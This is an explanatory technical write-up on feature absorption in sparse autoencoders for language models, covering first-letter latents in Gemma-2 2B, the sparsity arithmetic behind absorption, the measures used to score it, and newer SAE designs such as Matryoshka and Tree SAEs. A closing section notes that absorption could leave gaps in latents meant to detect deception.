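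The comparison arguably favors the probe, which had labels and only one job, while an SAE has to represent everything in the vector. Chanin and colleagues reply that they tested only latents that look like first-letter detectors to anyone who inspects them, so it is reasonable to expect them to detect first letters. This justifies the test, but a somewhat lower score could still result simply from learning without labels. It is more revealing to look at which words the latents miss and what is active in their place.

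The latents affect the model's answers. In one experiment, the researchers set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen other letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the model often switched to the new letter. The averages hide the fact that the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. We should expect this if another latent supplies the letter for some tokens.

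### The case of "short"

The clearest example comes from an SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, which corresponds to a recall of about 68% if all of its errors are misses. In a prompt with a series of S words, latent 6510 was active on every one except " short", although the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it.

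Latent 1085 was active on " short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as " short" and "SHORT", so it seems to represent the word's meaning. But its decoder direction also points slightly towards the probe's direction for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510.

Latent 1085 makes up for this by being about five times as active. (The comparison has to be with latent 6510 on other words, since 6510 is inactive on " short".) If 6510 normally has activity a, the two latents add about the same amount along the S direction:

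- latent 6510 on a typical S word: a × 0.6 = 0.6a
- latent 1085 on " short": 5a × 0.12 = 0.6a

To check whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time. They set a latent to zero, let the model continue, and measured the change in

m = logit(correct letter) − mean logit of the other 25 letters

The acronym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues used the strongest wrong letter instead of the mean. The SAE study also added the reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the model's behaviour.

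Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. This alone doesn't show that the S component is responsible, because the model might need to recognize the word before it can name its letter. So the researchers removed only the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction and repeated the test. Ablating the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

A cosine of 0.12 means the S component is only about 1.4% of the squared length of the latent's direction. The other 98.6%, which presumably includes the meaning of "short", hardly affected the answer. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 represents the letter as well as the word, at least for this token.

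Gemma-2 2B's vector for " short" contains the S direction, and the probe finds it there. The SAE doesn't represent that direction with the latent where we would look for it, but this doesn't mean that the model treats " short" differently from other S words. In a discussion of the online summary of *A is for Absorption*, Joseph Bloom, who supervised the project and had worked on the GPT-J study with Watkins, described absorption as measurement error in the SAE.

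### How a latent can skip one word

In the same discussion, Bloom suggested how a latent for S words could be inactive at " short" even if the S direction is present there. The encoder could learn an exception by responding to the S direction and subtracting whatever is distinctive about " short".

Take a simple case with two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The parent direction p means "starts with S", and the child direction c means "short". An ordinary S word has the vector p, and " short" has the vector p + c. Let the parent latent's encoder use the direction p − c. Its activity is then

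- on an ordinary S word: (p − c) · p = 1
- on " short": (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

This latent's decoder direction can still be exactly p. Whenever the latent is active, it then adds only the "starts with S" direction, so the exception can't be detected from what it adds.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

An SAE could represent " short" with two latents, one for p and one for c. Each would have an activity of 1, so the L1 penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2. Or it could use one merged latent that covers both. Decoder directions must have length 1, and p + c has length √2, so the merged direction is (p + c)/√2. To rebuild the vector, the latent needs an activity of √2:

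√2 · (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The merged version therefore has the lower loss for any positive λ, though a smaller λ makes the difference smaller.

The SAE keeps the parent latent to represent S words that have no latent of their own, but that latent doesn't fire on " short", an exception called absorption.

Soon after the original paper, the same group tested this on artificial data in *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*. They built 50-dimensional vectors from four perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. One direction, the parent, was present in 25% of the vectors, and another, the child, in 5%. When all four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When the child occurred only together with the parent, the parent's latent switched off whenever the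 child was present, and the child's latent had an activation of 1.42, close to √2.

At these rates, the parent occurs without the child in 20% of the vectors. The average penalty from the two latents is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 if they stay separate, and 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271 with absorption.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent latent when both are present | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent when both are present | 1 | 1.41 |
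| L1 penalty when both are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty when only the parent is present | 1 | 1 |
| Average L1 penalty | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the average penalty by about 10%. The SAE had enough latents for all four directions, so a shortage of latents can't be the cause.

Merging the parent and child latents reduces the L1 penalty even when one is weaker than the other. If the parent has strength a and the child b, the penalty is a + b for separate latents and √(a² + b²) for a merged one, which is always less. For " short", the S component is a small part of the merged direction, with a cosine of 0.12. If it were at right angles to the rest, merging would reduce the L1 penalty on that token by only about 10%. But the Gemma Scope SAEs use a penalty on the number of active latents, so removing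 one reduces the penalty by the same amount however weak it is. This may make small components especially easy to absorb.

The later conference version of *A is for Absorption* states more generally that optimizing for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying concepts form a hierarchy. It proves this for the simple case of one parent and one child, with feature directions p and c. The degree of absorption, δ, ranges from 0 to 1. On a token like " short", the parent latent has an activity of 1 − δ, while the child latent has an activity of 1 and adds c + δp to the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the two activities, 2 − δ, so it falls as δ rises.

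The proof leaves out the rule about length, however. The direction c + δp is longer than 1, which makes the saving look larger than it would be under that rule. If we rescale the direction to length 1, the child latent's activity rises to √(1 + δ²), and the penalty becomes

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This also keeps falling as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds. The drop is from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1.

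### Is absorption the best solution or a trap?

The derivation compares only two arrangements, so it doesn't rule out a third that is better than both. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal solution must meet under an L1 penalty with directions of length 1. Under these conditions, an optimal SAE never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is, unless the two have the same direction. The "Labrador" and "dog" latents therefore can't both keep their natural meanings, since every Labrador is a dog. Absorption avoids this conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive, so that the "dog" latent is active only for kinds of dog that have no latent of their own.

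Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found that none of the about 14 million ordered pairs formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke it. This agrees with the theory, but the test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the more specific latent is strongly active even once while the general one is inactive. Pairs can still fail the test, and some did when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code.

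Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain absorption differently in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that hierarchies of concepts can produce absorption at a partial minimum, a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve the loss. Training can get stuck there even if a better solution exists.

Better training might avoid absorption if it is only a local minimum, but will produce it more reliably if it is the best solution under the loss. In the second case, researchers have to change the loss or the design. The arithmetic for a strict hierarchy and an L1 penalty supports the second view, because the absorbed arrangement has a lower loss than the one we want.

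### Partial absorption

First letters are an extreme case because the hierarchy has no exceptions. For example, the token " short" always starts with S. The toy experiments also covered looser relations.

In one, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. With a weak penalty, the parent's latent stayed active when both were present, but only at 0.61. With a penalty four times as strong, the parent's latent switched off completely in those cases. The merged latent was then also active, at 0.70, when the child occurred alone. If it weights the two directions equally, it reconstructs c alone as about half c and half p. So a strong enough penalty can favour absorption even where absorption makes the reconstruction worse.

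In another, the child always came with the parent, but the parent's strength varied slightly. A merged latent adds p and c in a fixed ratio, so it can't match every case, and the parent's latent made up the difference. Its activity was 0.20 when the parent was at its normal strength of 1, 0.10 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. The group calls this partial absorption. Real vectors surely vary this way too, and Bloom reports that the researchers also saw it in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

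The toy experiments also suggested a remedy, which is to make the encoder and decoder use the same weights. Absorption needs an encoder that excludes " short" and a decoder that doesn't, so shared weights should prevent it. They did in the toy data, even when the group packed ten directions into nine dimensions, which is closer to the crowding in a real model, though the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. The group hadn't tried the remedy on a language model.

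### Feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. In feature splitting, several specific latents often replace one general latent as SAEs get larger. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with lowercase "l", and latent 7657 is active on tokens that start with capital "L".

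This split does little harm. Each latent follows a rule that a person can state, and together the latents cover the letter, so they can be combined into a single L detector. After absorption, by contrast, the main latent's rule is more like "starts with S, except for 'short' and an unknown number of other words", and the missing cases are in latents that seem to be about something else.

Dorrell argues that feature absorption and feature splitting are mathematically the same, because absorption is a split in which one of the categories is "none of the others". A commenter on the online summary similarly asked why absorption should count as a fault, when the latent might simply mean "starts with E and not 'elephant'". One answer is that listing every exception requires the labels that SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary.

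Absorption also makes circuits harder to read. A circuit for spelling would ideally contain one latent for words starting with E. With absorption, it needs that latent plus separate ones for words such as "Europe" and "elephant". Absorption may be why Anthropic's graph for "DAG" has no feature for "starts with D".

The absorbing latents don't always match a single word. Bloom described one that responds strongly to "assistance" and weakly to "help", and absorbs the first-letter features for both A and H.

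To separate the two phenomena, the researchers trained probes that could use only a few latents. If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. For L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, no extra latent helped much. A latent for one word can't raise F1 much because it covers few tokens.

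### Measuring the absorption rate

With the legitimate splits identified, Chanin and colleagues counted absorption in four steps for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent at that token.
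4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one's.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

Suppose the probe is right about 500 S tokens and the main latents miss 60 of them. If 25 of the 60 pass the fourth step, the absorption rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%. The other 35 misses either have another explanation or are cases of absorption that the method fails to detect. Chanin and colleagues present absorption as only a partial explanation for low recall.

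The researchers chose both thresholds by looking at the data. The cosine threshold is a weak filter. Vectors in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large, about one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with any given probe. They use this threshold mainly to avoid running ablations on obviously unrelated latents. The evidence for absorption comes from the ablation threshold, which they say could be set anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 with similar results. In a typical case, the absorbing latent has an effect above 6, and no other latent reaches 0.5.

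The absorption rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, and the derivation can explain both. A larger SAE can have more latents that match single words, and each of these can absorb a first-letter feature. A sparser SAE is trained with a stronger sparsity penalty, so absorption reduces its loss by more. Part of the increase with size could also come from the measure, which requires one latent to dominate. If a smaller SAE spreads the information about a word over several latents, the measure is more likely to miss absorption.

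Making the SAE smaller or less sparse can reduce absorption, but a less sparse SAE tends to have lower precision. Absorption rates also varied widely between letters, and absorption occurred even in latents with high recall. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size and sparsity won't solve the problem.

The original study covered one language model and one type of SAE. For the conference version, the researchers also trained SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty on two more small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in both. Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty but allow only a fixed number of active latents. In these SAEs, merging two latents allows another one to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

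The measured rate is probably too low. It includes a token only if the main latents are completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. It also misses cases where two latents both carry the first-letter information. If their effects were 3.0 and 2.5, the token wouldn't count because the gap is only 0.5, although both latents clearly matter.

### Why the measure stops at layer 17

The F1 comparison covers all 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B, but the absorption rate covers only layers 0 to 17, because the ablation step works only while the information about the letter is still at the word itself. In the prompt about " dog", the model writes its answer several tokens after the word, so attention heads have to move that information to the end of the prompt, as the letter movers do in GPT-2 small.

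Using activation patching on a sample prompt, Chanin and colleagues found that the first-letter information moves from the word to the end of the prompt around layer 18, about two thirds of the way through the model. GPT-2 small starts to move the letters of an acronym at roughly the same relative depth. After layer 18, removing a latent at " dog" has almost no effect on the answer, because the letter has already moved to the end of the prompt. An absorption rate measured there would be close to zero, however much absorption had occurred in the SAE.

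The researchers expect absorption to continue in the later layers, but they chose a measure that could show an effect on the model's answers over one that would work in every layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, drops the ablation step so that its measure works in every layer. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies.

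## First-letter tests of newer sparse autoencoders

Researchers now often test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on first letters. Two examples are *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which studies how SAEs are affected when weights are removed from the language model. Both use the version of the test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that David Chanin and Joseph Bloom of the original absorption study helped to build. The SAEBench team used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which they trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small.

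### How SAEBench scores absorption

In place of the original measure's ablation step, *SAEBench* adds up what each latent contributes to the letter's direction. The contribution of latent i is

fᵢ · (dᵢ · w)

where fᵢ and dᵢ are the latent's activity and direction, as before, and w is the direction of the letter's probe, scaled to length 1. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from the latents that count as absorbing. If M is smaller than the amount of the letter's direction in the model's own vector, the word's score is

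A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all words whose first letter the probe gets right.

Suppose a word's vector contains 10 units of the S direction. If the main latent supplies 6 and two other latents supply 2 each, the score is 4/10, or 0.4. The new score therefore includes partial and shared absorption, which the original measure misses and which the SAEBench team had often seen when inspecting SAEs by hand.

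The score also depends on which latents count as absorbing. The settings in the SAEBench paper count any latent with a positive contribution, however small. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe stricter settings for the same test. At most three latents can count, each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. So scores from two papers may not be comparable, even if both cite SAEBench.

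On Gemma-2 2B, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption scores. As in the original study, absorption fell when more latents were active per token and rose with SAE size. The Matryoshka SAE was the only design that got just slightly worse with size, and it had the best scores at the usual levels of sparsity.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named this design after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. On Gemma-2 2B, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the model's vector without the latents that come later:

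loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², taken over the dictionary sizes m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss has another term, which keeps latents from going permanently silent.)

This penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, " short" has the vector p + c, with p for the letter and c for the word. Suppose the S latent is in a small dictionary and the latent for "short" appears only in a larger one. If the S latent is active, the small dictionary reconstructs p and has a squared error of 1. If the S latent is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. The large dictionary reconstructs the whole vector either way, so absorption adds 1 to the loss, though it still frees an active latent for other uses. There is no such penalty when both latents first appear in the same dictionary, because every dictionary then contains both or neither.

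Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per token. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance in the model's vectors explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run.

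### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that small dictionaries also cause problems, because when an SAE has too few latents, a latent for one concept takes on part of a correlated concept.

We can see why in a dictionary with room for only one latent. Suppose a fifth of the tokens that contain p also contain c. If we leave out the bias terms, a latent that points exactly along p has an average squared error of 0.20 on the tokens that contain p, all of it from the missing c. A latent that points along p + 0.24c has an error of about 0.15. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower for a slightly wrong direction, even with no penalty on activity.

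Absorption occurs when the latent for "short" takes over part of "starts with S", while hedging occurs when the latent for "starts with S" picks up a little of "short". Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow by design, so they may reduce absorption but increase hedging. The absorption score is a poor measure of this tradeoff because a hedging latent still activates on the right words and still supplies the letter's direction.

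### Tree SAEs

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. A latent can have a parent, and it can be active only when its parent is:

f*(child) = f(child) if f*(parent) > 0, and 0 otherwise

If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the S latent must be active whenever the latent for "short" is. Each level of the tree, together with the more general levels, also has to reconstruct the model's vector, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method regularly moves latents that never activate to parents that still have a lot of error to explain.

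The weakness is that each latent has only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, but it also describes size. If training places the "short" latent under a size latent, the tree doesn't force the S latent to be active, and the "short" latent can still absorb the letter.

Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs with two and four levels on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and 32 to 80 of them active per token. They plot the first-letter scores without listing values. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well, and both had less absorption than TopK SAEs at every sparsity. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the vectors better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is that many latents never activate, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree structure. Some parent latents also don't point towards their child's concept.

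### Groups of latents

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some concepts, such as the months of the year, need several directions, and that ordinary SAEs split these concepts up. Their design, SASA, arranges latents in groups of six that switch on and off together. For each token, it activates 20 of 4,096 groups. Because this limit applies to groups rather than individual latents, SASA can use several latents in a group for one concept without activating more groups, which reduces the pressure to split the concept.

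They compared it with three other designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 latents for each. The table shows the average share of the letter's direction that came from absorbing latents.

| Design | 60 active latents | 120 active latents | 240 active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Matryoshka | 17.9% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
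| SASA | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% |

SASA has the lowest absorption at 120 and 240 active latents, but not at 60. With half as many latents in total, TopK beats it at both 60 and 120. SASA also reconstructs the model's vectors less well. At 120 active latents, replacing them with SASA's output preserves 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the others. A language model was also less accurate at predicting from a short description when a SASA group would be active, perhaps because one group covers several related things.

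### The results on GPT-2 small

The two studies of GPT-2 small seem to disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which do better than TopK SAEs in layer 5 but worse in layer 7. Part of the difference comes from sparsity and the choice of measure. Cao and colleagues tested only SAEs with at most 80 active latents. At 60 active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi also found slightly less "full" absorption in Matryoshka SAEs (19.3%) than in TopK SAEs (22.0%). Like the original measure, this one counts only words on which no main latent is active. Matryoshka SAEs do clearly worse than TopK SAEs at 120 and 240 active latents.

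Small models may also be poorly suited to this test. *SAEBench* found substantially different absorption patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2 2B, and its team suspects that small models represent concepts such as spelling too weakly.

More surprisingly, absorption rises in every row of the table as the number of active latents increases. If sparsity causes absorption, SAEs with more active latents should have less of it, as they do on Gemma-2 2B. One possible reason is the F1 threshold for adding a further main latent. If a less sparse SAE spreads a letter over many latents, each may raise F1 too little to qualify, and the test then counts them as absorbing. That would be a different fault from a latent for a single word taking over the letter.

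No one seems to have published a measurement of absorption on the acronym prompts. García-Carrasco and colleagues didn't use SAEs, so absorption can't have distorted their circuit of eight heads, but it would matter when describing what those heads read in terms of SAE latents. Head 8.11 reads from the residual stream in layer 8, close to the vectors in the layer 7 study. An SAE might have a latent for the token " W", but for " Amp" we would need to know whether a latent for "starts with A" is active or a latent for the word supplies the A instead.

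### What the best latent for a letter detects

All these scores assume that, apart from some gaps, the main latent for S means "starts with S". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using 36 SAEs from SAEBench trained on Gemma-2 2B. Half were TopK SAEs and half used an L1 penalty. They recorded which latents were active on 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task. For each letter, they looked for latents active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

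This gave 936 SAE-letter pairs. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of them (9% for TopK SAEs and 2% for the others). In another 55%, the latent was active on nearly all tokens that start with the letter (a median of 97%), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, so only about a third of the tokens that activated it start with the letter.

Requiring 70% coverage favours broad latents, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the latent with the highest F1. This was the same latent as before in 63% of cases, and the share of close matches was still 5%.

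The extra tokens often have the letter second or soon after the start of a word inside the token. The latent for B, for example, is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, the chosen latents are active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with the letter in neither position. The researchers summarize the concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Even this is loose, since none of the simple rules they tried, such as "the letter is among the first two", had a typical F1 above 0.65.

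This changes how to interpret gaps in a latent's activation. If a latent never represented "starts with B", its failure to activate on a particular B word may not be an exception to that rule. This also affects precision, which the absorption score leaves out.

### Missed words that no latent absorbs

Zhang and colleagues also examined the words the latents miss, many of which aren't English. For example, the latent for B misses Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-", and the latent for M misses verbs with a similar Indonesian prefix. The researchers conclude that no other latent absorbs these tokens, because Gemma-2 2B itself encodes their first letter weakly.

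Their numbers support this for the broad latents, which miss only about 3% of their letter's tokens. The probe correctly classifies just 36% of those missed tokens, compared with 97% of the tokens on which the latent is active. In the other groups of SAE–letter pairs, the latent misses 18% to 30% of the letter's tokens, but the probe classifies 81% to 94% of those correctly. Weak encoding therefore explains a small number of misses, but not the large gaps that led to the idea of absorption. It also hardly affects the absorption rate, because both the original measure and SAEBench include only words that the probe classifies correctly.

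One TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents shows both kinds of miss. Its main latent for S does not activate on 682 of the S tokens in the test set. Other latents absorb 486 of these, including 306 absorbed by a single latent for the fragment "st".

The "st" latent is also active on tokens such as "estanding", which don't start with "s". This is a problem for the usual explanation of absorption, which assumes a strict hierarchy. The researchers found 7,067 absorbing latents across the 31 SAEs that had any, and about half of the tokens that activated these latents didn't start with the relevant letter. They also report that no absorbing latent is active only where its main latent is, but that result is nearly automatic, since a latent counts as absorbing because it is active where the main latent is inactive. The tokens that don't start with the letter are stronger evidence, and they suggest that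 overlap between two concepts can be enough for absorption, which would also be a problem for Tree SAEs.

The analysis also shows how a main latent goes silent. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its value is positive and among the K largest. With K at 20, the main latent had a positive value on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only an absorbing-type latent was active, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. So the encoder usually responded to the letter, but other latents had larger values than the main one. With K at 80 or more, the main latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, not close to the cut-off.

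Zhang and colleagues also measured absorption in TopK SAEs without a probe, which is evidence that it isn't an artefact of the probe. They counted the letter's tokens on which a more specific latent is active but no main latent is. Their measure had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based one.

### A low score from a poor latent

An SAE can also avoid absorption by having main latents that are active on almost everything. Zhang and colleagues compared TopK SAEs that have the same number of latents, about 65,000, but different sparsity:

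| | 40 active latents | 160 active latents | 640 active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the letter's tokens where only a more specific latent is active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision of the main latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

With 640 active latents, absorption disappears because the main latent hardly distinguishes one letter from another. It is active on at least half of the tokens for about nine letters. Comparisons of absorption therefore also need to report precision or F1 and use SAEs of similar sparsity.

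Researchers also know less about the reliability of the absorption score than about others in SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the tests by rerunning them with new random seeds, following their scores during training and, where possible, trying them on artificial data with known concepts. Two of the six were too unreliable to use. The audit left out absorption because that test diagnoses one fault rather than measuring general quality.

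### From spelling to other concepts

People who want to monitor a model care more about concepts such as deception than about spelling, and a deception detector with unknown gaps would be a serious problem.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

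The best evidence on whether letter scores predict other gaps comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who extended the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. On GPT-2 small, the designs ranked differently on letters and on these families. With 60 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption of the four designs on letters, at 17.9%. On the families they had 32.0%, compared with about 49% for TopK and BatchTopK, so choosing among these three designs by letter score would have ruled out the one with the least absorption on the families.

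The two scores can move in opposite directions within one design. In a smaller SASA model with 30 active latents, shrinking each group from six latents to two lowered absorption on letters from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised it on the families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Some of the rise may come from the scoring, which treats each group as one unit for the families but scores latents separately for letters. The family scores also vary a lot between training runs. For TopK with 120 active latents, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points.

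These families are still much simpler than deception. Each has between 4 and 16 members, and a word such as "Tuesday" nearly always belongs to the same family. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes, so it is hard to get the reliable labels needed to train the test's probe.

There seems to be no published absorption score for deception. The theory gives a reason to expect gaps in a general deception latent, because a more specific latent, such as one for phishing emails, could take over some of its cases. But we can infer little about the size of those gaps from a low absorption score on first letters. A direct test would need labelled examples of several kinds of deception, and would check whether a latent that detects most kinds fails to activate on one of them.
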